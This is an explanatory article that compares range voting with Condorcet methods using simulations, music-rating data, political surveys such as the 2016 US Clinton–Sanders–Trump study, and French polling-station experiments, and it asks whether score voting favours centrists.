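Whether range voting or a Condorcet method does better depends on what makes a candidate good. Range voting has a clear advantage when candidates are equally good on average and voters differ in how strongly they feel, because rankings then leave out the information that separates the candidates. It also came first in *The 3-candidate left-middle-right scenario* (Smith, 2006), which placed the candidates on a single line. If the best candidate is the one nearest the centre of a large, symmetrical electorate, majorities already pick that candidate, and rescaled scores can only do worse.

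Strategic voting could put range voting behind a Condorcet method even in Smith's most favourable model. Range voting scores 79.0% when voters exaggerate, while a Condorcet method scores 85.2% when they vote honestly. Smith accepts that supporters of Condorcet methods could use this comparison in their defence, but thinks voters would have to be deluded to behave this way, since honesty is not always the best strategy under those methods either. Yet if ranking a strong rival last usually backfires, as Wolk and colleagues found, voters could sensibly rank honestly under a Condorcet method and exaggerate under range voting.

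## Do score winners and Condorcet winners coincide in real ratings and surveys?

Unlike simulations, ratings by real people don't require researchers to assume what voters think. Researchers can use one set of ratings to find both the range winner and the Condorcet winner. To find the Condorcet winner, they count each person who rated X above Y as a vote for X over Y, however small the gap.

In German ratings of politicians, range voting and a Condorcet method picked different winners about 5% of the time. In a large collection of music ratings, range voting failed to pick the Condorcet winner about 23% of the time. But in a 2016 American survey, the same people produced two different Condorcet winners, depending on which ballot they filled in.

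### Seven musicians and 60,000 listeners

Yahoo released 11.6 million ratings of musical artists, made by nearly two million users on a scale from 0 to 100. In *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, Hansen (2016) searched the 500 artists with the most ratings for groups of seven in which at least 60,000 users had rated every artist. Hansen treated each of the 61,566 groups as an election, with the artists as candidates and those users as voters.

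Only 70 of these elections had no Condorcet winner. The table shows how often four rules elected the Condorcet winner in the remaining elections, and in the subsets with the most voters.

| Rule | 60,000+ voters | 70,000+ voters | 80,000+ voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 81.5% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| Range voting | 77.4% | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Approval of exactly two artists | 71.2% | 68.0% | 67.6% |
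| Plurality | 60.6% | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Range voting did not elect the Condorcet winner in nearly 13,900 elections. One likely reason is that listeners used only a few parts of the scale. Almost 30% of the ratings were 0, about 24% were 90 and about 12% were 100. Suppose two listeners give X 100 and Y 90, while a third gives X 0 and Y 90. X beats Y head-to-head by 2 to 1, but Y has the higher total, 270 to 200.

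The number of elections makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Twenty artists can form 77,520 different groups of seven, so a small set of very popular artists could have produced all 61,566 elections. Any two of those 20 artists appear together in 8,568 of the groups. If one of them usually wins head-to-head and the other usually has the higher average, the same disagreement can recur thousands of times.

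Chance has little effect on totals from 60,000 voters, so raising the minimum to 70,000 should not by itself reverse the order of Borda and range voting, turning a four-point deficit into a four-point lead. A more likely explanation is that the larger elections feature a different mix of artists. The data therefore don't settle which of the two rules elects the Condorcet winner more often.

Earlier research on Netflix ratings broke ties between equally rated films in favour of the one with the lowest identification number. When Hansen tried this with musicians, plurality almost always elected the artist with the lowest number, so he broke ties at random instead. He left ties unbroken when looking for the Condorcet winner, so a listener who gave two artists a 90 did not count for either in the comparison between them.

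Hansen found the results strikingly close to Merrill's simulations of a "random society" with seven candidates, in which Borda elected the Condorcet winner 85.3% of the time and plurality 52.0%. But 35.7% of Merrill's elections had no Condorcet winner, compared with 0.11% of Hansen's. Because Merrill's model overestimates cycles so much, the similar efficiency figures are weak evidence for it.

The listeners were also rating artists to get better recommendations, not voting, so they had a reason to be accurate and no reason to exaggerate. Every listener in an election had rated all seven artists, whereas many real voters know little about minor candidates. A 0 could mean "never play again", a request that has no clear equivalent on a ballot.

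Hansen was mainly interested in a different rule, which shows each voter a few random pairs of candidates and asks which of the two they prefer. With three of the 21 possible pairs on each ballot, this rule elected the Condorcet winner 95.4% of the time, more often than range voting did with scores for all seven candidates.

### Ratings of politicians and parties

Political ratings show closer agreement. In the German surveys that Green-Armytage and colleagues turned into three-candidate elections, minimax and range voting with the original ratings chose different politicians 4.8% of the time. Hansen's comparison had seven candidates, which gives the methods more chances to disagree, so the gap between the two figures does not show that politics differs from music.

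Lachat and Laslier (2024), in *Alternatives to plurality rule for single-winner elections*, extended the comparison to many countries. They used party ratings from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a survey with the same questions for voters in different countries. They simulated the winners under several rules, including range voting, instant runoff, approval voting and majority judgment. They then measured how often the rules produced different winners and looked for features of a country's politics that explain the differences, such as the number of parties and how hostile their supporters are to one another.

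This approach isolates what Lachat and Laslier call the "mechanical effects" of a rule, its effects when opinions stay the same and only the counting rule changes. Parties and voters could respond to a new rule in ways that make the differences larger or smaller. *Electoral outcomes versus voters' preferences* (Barbaro, Kurella and Roth, 2024) cites the study as recent evidence that different voting methods can produce different outcomes.

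Two surveys from the Austrian state of Styria found more agreement. Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019), in *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, used an online survey about the 2015 state election and repeatedly redrew their sample to see how much the results depended on who had taken part. The rules, including several forms of evaluative voting, largely agreed, and majority cycles mattered little.

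At the next state election, in 2019, Darmann and a colleague questioned 937 people leaving nine polling stations in the city of Graz. They weighted the answers to match the official results at those stations, because supporters of left-wing and liberal parties had been more willing to take part. The Greens won under eight of the nine rules tested and beat every other party head-to-head. The conservative ÖVP won under the ninth rule, which elects the party with the fewest last places.

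The rules agreed much less about the lower places. The liberal NEOS came last of six parties under plurality but did far better in head-to-head comparisons, where three of its contests were decided by less than three percentage points. Styria was electing a parliament by proportional representation, so the respondents were not choosing a single winner.

Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built elections from non-political rankings, including sports results and music charts. Most of these elections had a Condorcet winner, and different voting rules often chose the same winner, although some datasets behaved differently. The elections contain only rankings, so they cannot show which winners range voting would have chosen.

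### Clinton, Sanders and Trump in 2016

The most detailed comparison comes from a survey of American adults in the last six days of the 2016 presidential campaign. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 2,347 people. Of these, 1,159 saw the four main nominees: Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein. The other 1,188 saw those four and five others, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, the runners-up in the Democratic and Republican primaries.

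Everyone filled in a plurality ballot, an approval ballot, a range ballot from 0 to 5 and a ranked ballot with room for three names. They also rated from 0 to 5 how much they "honestly" wanted each candidate to be elected, regardless of that candidate's chances.

With four candidates, Clinton won under every rule. With nine, the winner depended on the rule:

| Measure | Clinton | Sanders | Trump | Winner |
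|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 31.4% | 20.0% | 27.8% | Clinton |
| Instant runoff, last three candidates | 33% | 28% | 39% | Clinton, by 54% to 46% over Trump |
| Approval voting | 39.8% | 39.3% | 33.7% | Clinton, but too close to call |
| Range voting, average | 2.32 | 2.72 | 2.00 | Sanders |
| Honest rating, average | 2.11 | 2.35 | 1.77 | Sanders |

In the survey, Clinton led Sanders by half a point under approval voting, but the sample was too small to show who would have won. An article about the survey in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists Sanders as the winner under both approval and range voting, though it also describes the approval result as a tie.

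Sanders's lead in the honest ratings depends little on the spacing of the grades. For each grade from 1 to 4, more people gave that grade or higher to Sanders than to Clinton. Clinton was ahead only at 5. Sanders would therefore keep the highest total under almost any spacing, unless nearly all the weight went to the top grade. This partly answers the objection that a sum depends on arbitrary numbers, although it still assumes that different people mean roughly the same thing by each grade.

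The survey is weak evidence of what would have happened in an actual election. Sanders had already lost the primaries and faced no general-election campaign. In the four-candidate group, Clinton led Trump by seven percentage points, compared with two in the national popular vote. Igersheim and colleagues warn that parties would have campaigned differently under another rule. The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, designed and commissioned the survey.

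### Two Condorcet winners from the same people

If the honest ratings are turned into head-to-head votes, Sanders beats Clinton by 54% to 46% and is the Condorcet winner. He is also the Condorcet winner on the range ballots, by 56% to 44%. But on the ranked ballots, Clinton beats Sanders by 51% to 49% and is the Condorcet winner. Range voting elected Sanders, so it chose the Condorcet winner by the first two measures but not by the third.

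A 51–49 result among about 1,200 respondents is well within sampling error, so it is uncertain which candidate the whole country preferred. But sampling error doesn't explain why the same respondents produced different results on different ballots.

One explanation is that some people abandoned Sanders on the ranked ballot because they thought only Clinton could beat Trump. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that a psychological effect like this may have contributed. But only 3.9% of those who honestly rated Sanders above Clinton ranked Clinton first. If only these people had switched, Sanders's 54% would have fallen by about two points, not five.

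The ranked ballot also leaves out some preferences that the rating scale records. Someone who ranked Trump, Cruz and Johnson used all three places and could not express a preference between Sanders and Clinton. On the rating scale, the same person could give Sanders a 1 and Clinton a 0, which counts as a full head-to-head vote for Sanders. Such voters probably favoured Sanders overall, since 13% of those who approved Trump also approved Sanders, while only 5% also approved Clinton.

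Ratings can also hide a voter's preference between two candidates. In an example from Igersheim and colleagues, one respondent gave both Clinton and Sanders a 5 but ranked Clinton first and Sanders second. When the two are compared, this respondent counts for Clinton on the ranked ballot and for neither candidate in the ratings. The six-step scale may therefore have hidden support for Clinton, just as the three-name limit may have hidden support for Sanders.

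The contest between Clinton and Trump supports this explanation. Clinton won it by 54% to 46% on all three measures, presumably because most people ranked at least one of the two and rated them differently.

Some respondents also made mistakes or changed their minds. In the nine-candidate group, 24.7% did not rank their three favourites in the order their honest ratings implied. More than half of these cases involved minor candidates. Another 2% of the group put the major-party nominee they disliked more among their top three, perhaps because they thought leaving the name off would hide their opposition. The researchers also reversed about 2% of ranked ballots and 3.6% of range ballots because respondents had apparently confused the top and bottom of the scale.

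Researchers therefore have to infer a Condorcet winner from incomplete records of people's preferences. When the leading candidates are within a few points of each other, the design of the ballot can determine which one they identify as the winner. Ballot design could also affect Hansen's figures, because a complete ranking would have forced or allowed listeners to put one artist above another when they had rated both at 90.

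Ratings and rankings matched better in German data. Barbaro and colleagues used a 2021 polling series in which people ranked their three favourite parties and rated all the main ones from −5 to +5. They built one set of rankings from the ratings alone and another that took the top three places from the stated order and the rest from the ratings. The two sets were "remarkably comparable". Some of that agreement is guaranteed, because both sets use the ratings for fourth to sixth place. Still, the result suggests that ratings usually reproduce people's stated order well enough, and that the American result depended on a close contest and a short ballot.

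### Did people score candidates honestly?

Unlike the French polling-station experiments, the 2016 survey also allows a direct comparison between votes and stated opinions. Respondents gave fewer extreme scores (0s and 5s) on their range ballots than in their honest ratings, the opposite of the exaggeration recommended in theory. In the nine-candidate group, 0s fell from 54.5% of honest ratings to 39.6% of range scores, 5s hardly changed (12.4% and 12.2%), and grades from 1 to 4 rose from 33% to 48%.

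Different wording may account for part of this. On the range ballot, 0 meant "Worse" and 5 meant "Better", while in the honest rating, 0 meant "Do not want this person elected". Someone could think Stein a fairly good candidate and still not want Stein to be president. Some respondents also answered only one of the two questions for a given candidate.

Respondents seem to have exaggerated their scores for their favourite's allies. Those who honestly rated Sanders below 5 gave him a range score that was, on average, 0.50 higher than their honest rating. Among those who also gave Clinton an honest 5, the average increase was 0.65. The table shows the same pattern for the other pairs.

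| Candidate honestly rated below 5 | Average increase | Increase among those who gave the ally a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton (ally: Sanders) | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Sanders (ally: Clinton) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Trump (ally: Cruz) | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Cruz (ally: Trump) | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Igersheim and colleagues interpret these increases as signs that voters strategically overstated support for their own camp. The evidence is suggestive at best, because ratings that start below 5, especially at 0, have more room to rise than to fall. Still, allies gained more than other candidates. Clinton's keenest supporters were helping Sanders, the one candidate who could overtake her, as they might if they saw Trump as the main threat. Sanders led Clinton by 0.24 points in the honest ratings and by 0.40 on the range ballots.

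The top four candidates finished in the same order on both measures, so insincere scoring did not change the winner. Few people voted insincerely under plurality either. In the nine-candidate group, 5.2% voted for someone other than the candidate they had rated highest.

On the approval ballot, about 18% approved neither Clinton nor Trump, although a strategic voter who regards those two as the frontrunners should approve one of them. Most of this group approved a single other candidate. They seem to have used the ballot to reject both frontrunners, even though this gave them no say between the two.

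These results probably understate how much people would exaggerate in a real election, because nobody's answers affected who became president. Each person also gave their scores and honest ratings in the same questionnaire, so anyone who wanted to appear consistent had a reason to repeat the same numbers.

### What adding five candidates changed

The survey assigned people to the two lists at random, so comparing their scores can show whether adding Sanders, Cruz and three others changed how people scored the original four. The table gives each candidate's result with four candidates, then with nine.

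| Candidate | Plurality | Approval voting | Range voting | Honest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 47.7% → 31.4% | 50.1% → 39.8% | 2.33 → 2.32 | 2.20 → 2.11 |
| Trump | 40.5% → 27.8% | 42.0% → 33.7% | 1.89 → 2.00 | 1.75 → 1.77 |
| Johnson | 8.3% → 4.5% | 20.7% → 12.2% | 1.59 → 1.50 | 1.30 → 1.07 |
| Stein | 3.5% → 0.3% | 11.5% → 5.1% | 1.30 → 1.21 | 1.03 → 0.78 |

The range averages barely moved, and chance could explain every change, which is evidence against widespread rescaling. People who preferred Sanders to Clinton would have had to lower Clinton's score to keep the 5 for their favourite, yet Clinton's average stayed the same. However, changes in opposite directions could cancel out in an average, and no respondent scored both lists.

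Plurality support fell because each person still had only one vote. Approval voting removes that limit, but with nine candidates, 49% still approved just one, and the average number of approvals rose only from 1.24 to 1.73 among those who approved anyone. The original four candidates kept the same order under approval voting, but their totals depended on who else was on the ballot.

Igersheim and colleagues conclude that range voting, in particular, is less sensitive to the list of candidates. Respondents' honest ratings complicate this conclusion, because Johnson's fell by 0.23 points and Stein's by 0.25, more than three times the sampling error of the difference. People may want a minor candidate elected less once the list includes someone they like better, even if their opinion of the minor candidate hasn't changed. If so, the range scores may have stayed stable because respondents graded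 each candidate separately, which voters who cared mainly about the result might not do.

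## Does range voting favour centrists?

Bernie Sanders had the highest average score in the 2016 American survey, and few people would call him a centrist. Yet many people expect range voting to help candidates in the middle, which supporters count as a virtue and critics as a recipe for blandness. The argument often runs together three kinds of candidate:

- A centrist stands near the middle of the range of opinion.
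- A broadly acceptable candidate gets at least a fair score from most voters, wherever those voters stand.
- A Condorcet winner would beat every other candidate head-to-head.

A candidate can be a centrist, broadly acceptable and the Condorcet winner, but these properties don't always go together. In the five-voter example, A is the Condorcet winner even though two voters score A at 0. B is broadly acceptable but loses to A head-to-head. Range voting mainly rewards broad acceptability. This often helps centrists, because a candidate in the middle is never very far from any voter, but in French experiments it also helped candidates well to the left.

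### The median voter and the mean voter

Suppose voters and candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter prefers the nearer of two candidates. Let M be the candidate nearest the median voter, who has no more than half the electorate on either side. Against a rival further right, the median voter and everyone to that voter's left prefer M, which gives M at least half the votes. The same argument in reverse applies to rivals further left. Apart from ties, M is therefore the Condorcet winner.

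The range winner also depends on how quickly scores fall with distance. If dislike grows with the square of the distance, the total dislike of a candidate at position *c*, over *n* voters, equals

*n* × (*c* − mean position of the voters)² + a constant.

The constant measures how spread out the voters are and is the same for every candidate, so if nobody rescales their scores, range voting elects the candidate nearest the mean voter.

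In this example, five voters have positions 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9, and two candidates have positions 2 and 5. The voters' median position is 2 and their mean is 4. The table compares scores of 100 minus the squared distance between voter and candidate with scores of 10 minus the distance.

| Voter's position | Squared: candidate at 2 | Squared: candidate at 5 | Plain: candidate at 2 | Plain: candidate at 5 |
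|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 75 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 99 | 84 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 91 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 64 | 91 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 51 | 84 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 410 | 425 | 34 | 31 |

The candidate at 2 wins a majority vote by 3 to 2. Range voting also elects this candidate if voters' dislike grows in proportion to distance. If dislike grows with squared distance, range voting elects the candidate at 5, because the two voters on the right then object very strongly to the candidate at 2. Either candidate could be called the centrist, since the candidate at 2 shares the median voter's position and the candidate at 5 is closer to the average position.

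If voters rescale their scores, the candidate at 2 wins the two-candidate race. But if a third candidate enters at 9 and voters base their rescaled scores on squared distance, the candidate at 5 wins with about 37.5 points out of 50. The candidate at 2 gets 30 and the newcomer gets 20.

The mean and the median coincide when opinion is symmetrical, but even then a middle candidate can lose if voters see little value in compromise. Suppose nearly all voters belong to two equal camps at opposite ends of the spectrum, each with its own candidate, and a third candidate stands halfway between. A handful of voters in the middle break the ties, making the third candidate the Condorcet winner. Under range voting, each camp's candidate averages about 5 out of 10, so the middle candidate needs more than about 5 from the camps. The middle candidate gets 7.5 from them if scores fall with the square of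 distance, and 5 if scores fall linearly. If both camps regard a compromise as nearly as bad as defeat, they might give only 2 or 3, and the middle candidate loses.

### How a middle candidate gets squeezed out

Plurality and instant runoff can reject a middle candidate whom both sides like fairly well, because they depend on first choices. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the candidates stand at 35, 50 and 66. The middle candidate is the first choice of only the 15.5% of voters between 42.5 and 58. The left candidate gets 42.5% and wins under plurality. Under instant runoff, the middle candidate is eliminated and the left candidate beats the right one by 50.5% to 49.5%. Yet the middle candidate would have beaten either of them head to head with at least 57.5%.

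*Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) calls this by its usual name, the "center squeeze". Range voting does not have this effect, because supporters of the outer candidates can give the middle one points without taking any from their favourite. If scores fall linearly with distance and every voter rescales, the middle candidate in this example averages about 6.1 out of 10 and neither rival averages more than 4.7.

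Brams (1988) points out in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?* that an extremist can win under plurality if two or more moderates split the centrist vote, while approval voting lets centrist voters support all the moderates. Range voting protects against vote splitting in the same way.

Instant runoff also keeps some extremists out. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) shows that it can have an "exclusion zone" in the middle of the line. If at least one candidate stands inside the zone, nobody outside it can win. Plurality has no comparable safeguard in that model. However, instant runoff can still eliminate the candidate nearest the median, and its protection against extremists weakens when voters are polarized.

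The squeeze may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) adapts an earlier spatial model to include voters who rank only some of the candidates, using the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. In the adapted model, the differences between instant runoff and Condorcet methods largely disappear, and candidates have much less reason to move to the centre under a Condorcet method. A similar problem could arise under range voting if partisans left the middle candidate blank and blanks counted as 0.

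### Smith's left, middle and right candidates

Smith tested range voting in this kind of race. In the 2006 model, Left stands at −1, Right at +1 and Middle at one of five points between them. The 23 voters are leftists, rightists, and centrists who lean left or right. Every voter values their favourite at 100 and their least favourite at 0. The value leftists and rightists give Middle depends on distance, either linearly or along one of two curves. Centrists value the outer candidate they prefer at anything from 10 to 90. Smith's program ran all 623,700 combinations with at least one voter of each kind.

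On range ballots, leftists and rightists score honestly, while centrists exaggerate by moving their second choice to 100 or 0, whichever is nearer. Smith added this exaggeration because range voting would otherwise have been perfect by construction. All voters are honest under the other rules. In the table, the "best" candidate has the highest total utility.

| Rule | Elects the best candidate | Average regret, as a multiple of range voting's |
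|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 95.4% | 1 |
| Borda | 89.2% | 3.7 |
| Condorcet method | 87.2% | 5.4 |
| Approval voting | 84.7% | 8.9 |
| Instant runoff | 83.7% | 7.7 |
| Plurality | 76.0% | 13.6 |

Middle is the Condorcet winner in about 79% of the combinations, those in which neither leftists nor rightists form a majority. In about 5% of the combinations, Middle is the Condorcet winner but instant runoff eliminates Middle. This usually harms voters as a whole, since Middle would have been the better choice for them in 26,539 of those cases and the worse choice in 4,606.

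The model favours Middle because centrists make up half the electorate on average. Range voting's lead also depends on leftists and rightists giving Middle an honest score. Under approval voting, where they can only approve Middle or not, the best candidate wins less often than under a Condorcet method.

Smith does not think the middle candidate should always win, and two examples show why. In one, 36 voters rank Left, Middle, Right; 35 rank Right, Middle, Left; and 29 rank Middle, Left, Right. Left wins under plurality and instant runoff, although Middle would beat either rival with at least 64 votes. Smith considers this a failure and likens it to Chile's presidential election of 1970, in which Salvador Allende came first and the centrist Radomiro Tomic last. (That Tomic would have beaten both rivals is Smith's inference from how their supporters probably felt.)

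In the other example, 21 voters strongly prefer Left, 20 strongly prefer Right, and only two put Middle first. Middle is again the Condorcet winner, but Smith would rather see Left win. Under range voting, Middle would need an average score of roughly 5 out of 10 from the 41 partisans to win. A Condorcet method elects Middle even if all 41 think Middle is barely better than the candidate they like least.

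### The 2012 French results, candidate by candidate

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments with real candidates at French polling stations. It compares the official first-round results from 2012 with the ballots of 2,340 volunteers in three places, each of which used its own scale.

The participants were further to the left than the country. To correct for this, the researchers weighted the 1,294 ballots on which people had given a usable report of their official vote. Among these participants, 41.1% had voted for François Hollande, compared with 28.6% nationally, so each Hollande voter's ballot counted as about 0.7 of a ballot. The table gives the corrected average scores and ranks for the top six of the ten candidates.

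| Candidate | Official vote | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 28.6% (1st) | 0.14 (1st) | 0.94 (1st) | 9.70 (1st) |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 27.2% (2nd) | −0.11 (4th) | 0.85 (3rd) | 7.74 (4th) |
| Marine Le Pen | 17.9% (3rd) | −0.35 (8th) | 0.68 (5th) | 4.98 (6th) |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 11.1% (4th) | 0.06 (3rd) | 0.78 (4th) | 8.22 (2nd) |
| François Bayrou | 9.1% (5th) | 0.11 (2nd) | 0.92 (2nd) | 8.22 (3rd) |
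| Eva Joly | 2.3% (6th) | −0.17 (5th) | 0.46 (6th) | 6.84 (5th) |

Hollande, the Socialist who became president, came first on every scale. Bayrou, the centrist, rose from fifth place to second or third, while Le Pen, on the far right, fell from third to between fifth and eighth. Bayrou finished only 0.02 points behind Hollande on the 0, 1, 2 scale, but that gap is far too small to separate them because fewer than 400 people cast a valid ballot on that scale.

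The correction makes the three places more comparable, but it doesn't account for differences between volunteers and other voters. It assumes, for example, that Le Pen voters who volunteered for the experiment scored the other candidates as Le Pen voters across France would have. If volunteers were more open to other parties than voters who didn't take part, the results exaggerate how much broadly acceptable candidates gain.

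### Inclusive and exclusive candidates

Candidates other than Bayrou also gained. Mélenchon, who stood well to Hollande's left, came second on the 0 to 20 scale, and Joly, a Green, overtook Le Pen on two of the three scales. Baujard and colleagues therefore explain the results by whether candidates are "inclusive" or "exclusive", rather than by centrism. Many voters like inclusive candidates at least moderately, while exclusive candidates arouse strong feelings for or against.

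The approval ballots show the difference. For each candidate, the table gives the share of people officially voting for someone else who also approved that candidate, and the average number of approvals on the ballots of the candidate's own voters.

| Candidate | Approved by non-voters | Approvals per ballot among own voters |
|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 33% | 2.52 |
| Mélenchon | 31% | 3.30 |
| Hollande | 30% | 2.77 |
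| Joly | 25% | 3.27 |
| Sarkozy | 19% | 2.07 |
| Le Pen | 12% | 2.41 |

Support from non-voters clearly separates the two groups, but the number of candidates their voters approved does not. Bayrou's voters approved hardly more candidates than Le Pen's. The scores are consistent with the first column. About half of voters gave Sarkozy and Le Pen the lowest grades, and more gave them high grades than middling ones. Hollande, Bayrou and Mélenchon received far fewer of the lowest grades and many more middling ones.

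Range voting helps inclusive candidates almost by definition, since an inclusive candidate is one who collects points outside a core of supporters. The experiment identified who these candidates were in France and showed how much the official vote understated their support. Joly won 2.3% of official votes, but about 27% of voters approved of her.

Baujard and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the ballot, which lets voters support several candidates, and partly to strategic voting in the official election. Of the participants who used the 0 to 20 scale, 8.8% had voted officially for someone other than the candidate they scored highest. Half of these votes went to Hollande and 3% to Bayrou. Hollande therefore gained from strategic voting in the official election and from broad support on the score ballots. These shares are rough because they come from a small number of ballots in one city.

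### Was Bayrou the Condorcet winner?

Baujard and colleagues describe Bayrou as "presumably the Condorcet winner" in both 2007 and 2012. The 2012 claim is doubtful. *France 2012 Presidential Election*, a page from advocates of range voting, finds that Hollande and Bayrou each beat every other candidate and that the contest between them was close. It concludes that one of them was the Condorcet winner, "probably Hollande".

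According to the same page, Bayrou won every head-to-head contest in a web experiment that Van der Straeten, Laslier and Blais (2013) describe in *Vote Au Pluriel*. More than 8,000 people took part, but they had chosen to visit the site, so they were not a random sample of voters. If Hollande was the Condorcet winner in 2012, range voting elected him on all three scales. If Bayrou was, he lost narrowly under range voting on the two short scales and by a wider margin on the long one.

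The case for Bayrou is much stronger in 2007, when he came third in the official first round and Sarkozy won the presidency. In *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*, Baujard and Igersheim describe an experiment in six polling stations in three towns. After correction to match the national vote, Bayrou led the approval count with 42.8%, ahead of the Socialist Ségolène Royal with 41.6% and Sarkozy with 35.9%. The participants also scored the candidates 0, 1 or 2, and Baujard and Igersheim say those results confirmed the approval results "in every respect". Jean-Marie Le Pen, Marine Le Pen's father, dropped from fourth place in the official vote to seventh.

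In ranked ballots from another French town, Faches-Thumesnil, Bayrou beat Sarkozy head to head by 52% to 48%, according to *Large experimental studies comparing 4 different voting systems in France 2007*. The ballots also illustrate the center squeeze, because Sarkozy won under the usual instant-runoff count, as *A "winner" under any voting rule?* reports. Bayrou won the same ballots under Coombs's method, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places.

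*Balinski & Laraki's Orsay Range Voting experiment* reports that Bayrou also had the highest average and median scores in Orsay, though Balinski and Laraki thought Sarkozy might still have won a national count of medians. All these samples are local, and Bayrou's corrected lead over Royal was only 1.2 points. Still, 2007 is the clearest French case in which a score ballot would probably have elected a centrist Condorcet winner whom the official system eliminated.

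### From 2002 to 2022

An earlier experiment, in 2002, used approval ballots in two towns. In that year's official election, Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round with 16.9% of the vote. On the corrected approval count, Jacques Chirac, the official winner, still came first, but Le Pen came fourth, behind the Socialist Lionel Jospin and Bayrou.

In 2017, the top three candidates on the corrected score ballots from Hérouville-Saint-Clair were Emmanuel Macron, Mélenchon and Hamon. Macron, a centrist, also won the official election. Hamon, from the left of the Socialist Party, came fifth in the national vote with about 6%, while Marine Le Pen came second. Once again, the score ballots helped candidates on the left as well as the centrist, and hurt the far right.

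Baujard and colleagues found that in 2017, negative grades hurt polarizing candidates mainly by helping minor ones. A candidate can therefore benefit from a scale that includes −1 without being centrist or widely liked.

Researchers ran another experiment at the 2022 election. In his preface to a November 2022 reissue of the 2012 study, Samuel Ferey looks forward to a comparison with 2017 and 2022 but gives no results.

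### Would candidates move to the centre?

All these experiments asked voters about candidates who were campaigning under the official rules. Ferey notes that a divisive message can help a candidate in France because about 20% of the vote may be enough to reach the second round. Under range voting, candidates would have different reasons to run and different messages to choose from.

*Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization* (Dellis and Oak, 2013) shows that the argument that a second vote favours moderate candidates can fail when people are free to decide whether to run. The argument starts from plurality voting, where leftists vote for a left-wing candidate, rightists for a right-wing one, and only centrists for the middle candidate. If everyone had a second vote, both wings would give theirs to the middle candidate, who would win easily.

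In their example, a community elects someone to set a tax rate. The voters' ideal rates run from 0 to 100%, with twice as many people per percentage point between 40% and 60% as elsewhere. Two potential candidates favour 50%, two favour a lower rate, and two favour a higher rate equally far from 50%. Running has a cost, and the winner sets their own ideal rate. Voters are sincere, but potential candidates think ahead when deciding whether to run.

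Under plurality, each wing runs one candidate, because a second would split its vote. If the wings stand further apart than 30% and 70%, a candidate at 50% can enter and win. If everyone must cast two votes, each wing can run two candidates without splitting its vote, and its supporters then have no vote left for the middle. Centrists vote for the middle candidate and one candidate on the nearer wing.

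When the wings stand at tax rates of 22% and 78%, each has the support of 30% of voters, and the centrists make up the other 40%. A middle candidate would get 40%, but so would each wing candidate, by adding half the second votes of the centrists on that side to the wing's own 30%. The middle candidate can win only if the wings are further apart, so the second vote allows more extreme tax rates than plurality does.

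Approval voting can allow even wider gaps, according to Dellis and Oak's general conditions. Suppose partisans approve only their own wing's candidates, while centrists approve the middle candidate and everyone on the nearer wing. Wings at almost 10% and 90% can then keep the middle candidate out.

Dellis and Oak did not study graded scores, but their example can be extended to cover them. If honest scores fall with squared distance, a candidate at 50% is at the mean and would beat any number of wing candidates. Only the cost of running could keep such a candidate out, and in this example running is worth the cost once the wings are more than about 14 points from the centre.

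| Rule and behaviour | Most extreme tax rates that can survive |
|---|---|
| Range voting, honest scores based on squared distance | about 36% and 64% |
| Plurality | 30% and 70% |
| Two compulsory votes | 22% and 78% |
| Approval voting, as described above | almost 10% and 90% |

In the table, range voting is the most moderate rule if partisans give the middle candidate an honest 6 or 7. If they use only the top and bottom scores in the way described, and so give that candidate a 0, it is as extreme as approval voting. The last row, however, depends on a particular pattern of approvals. If partisans approved every candidate they liked better than the average of the field, they would approve the middle candidate too, and the positions on the wings could not be sustained.

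Dellis and Oak also find that instant runoff leads to less polarization than plurality when candidates can choose whether to run. Running a second candidate on the same wing gains nothing under instant runoff, because votes transfer between the two.

### What candidates can promise

In the tax example, candidates cannot promise a rate they don't believe in. If parties can take any position to win votes, the position they choose depends largely on how voters fill in their ballots. With honest scores based on squared distance and no rescaling, two parties competing for the five voters at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 would both move to 4, the mean. If voters rescaled their scores, both parties would move to 2, the median.

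Strategic voters can also lead parties to adopt the median position. *Classical electoral competition under approval voting* assumes that voters follow Laslier's leader rule, under which they compare each candidate with the frontrunner in the polls. When policies lie on a single line, the only equilibrium is the policy that would win every head-to-head vote. Range voters who used the leader rule to give 10s and 0s would produce the same result.

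But in *Policy convergence under approval and plurality voting*, Dellis and Oak (2007) find that plurality leads to the median voter's ideal policy in their model, while approval voting may not. Their candidates can also promise anything, but they care about policy and decide for themselves whether to run. The results differ mainly because the earlier model takes the set of parties as given, while Dellis and Oak let allies enter the race together.

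Dellis (2009), in *Would letting people vote for multiple candidates yield policy moderation?*, adds strategic voters to a model with free entry and again finds that allowing multiple votes can make policy either more moderate or more extreme. The Borda count moderates policy most when every candidate has a real chance of winning. When some candidates run only as spoilers, approval voting can lead to more moderate policies than Borda. In *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization*, Barbaro also finds little support for the optimistic view of approval voting and more support for Borda and head-to-head majorities.

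Simulations with fixed parties are more encouraging. Crosson and Tsebelis (2021), in *Multiple Vote Electoral Systems*, find that giving voters several votes pulls results towards the centre even when politics has more than one dimension. The pull is weak when parties cluster in opposite corners, but adding even a very small party outside the clusters strengthens it.

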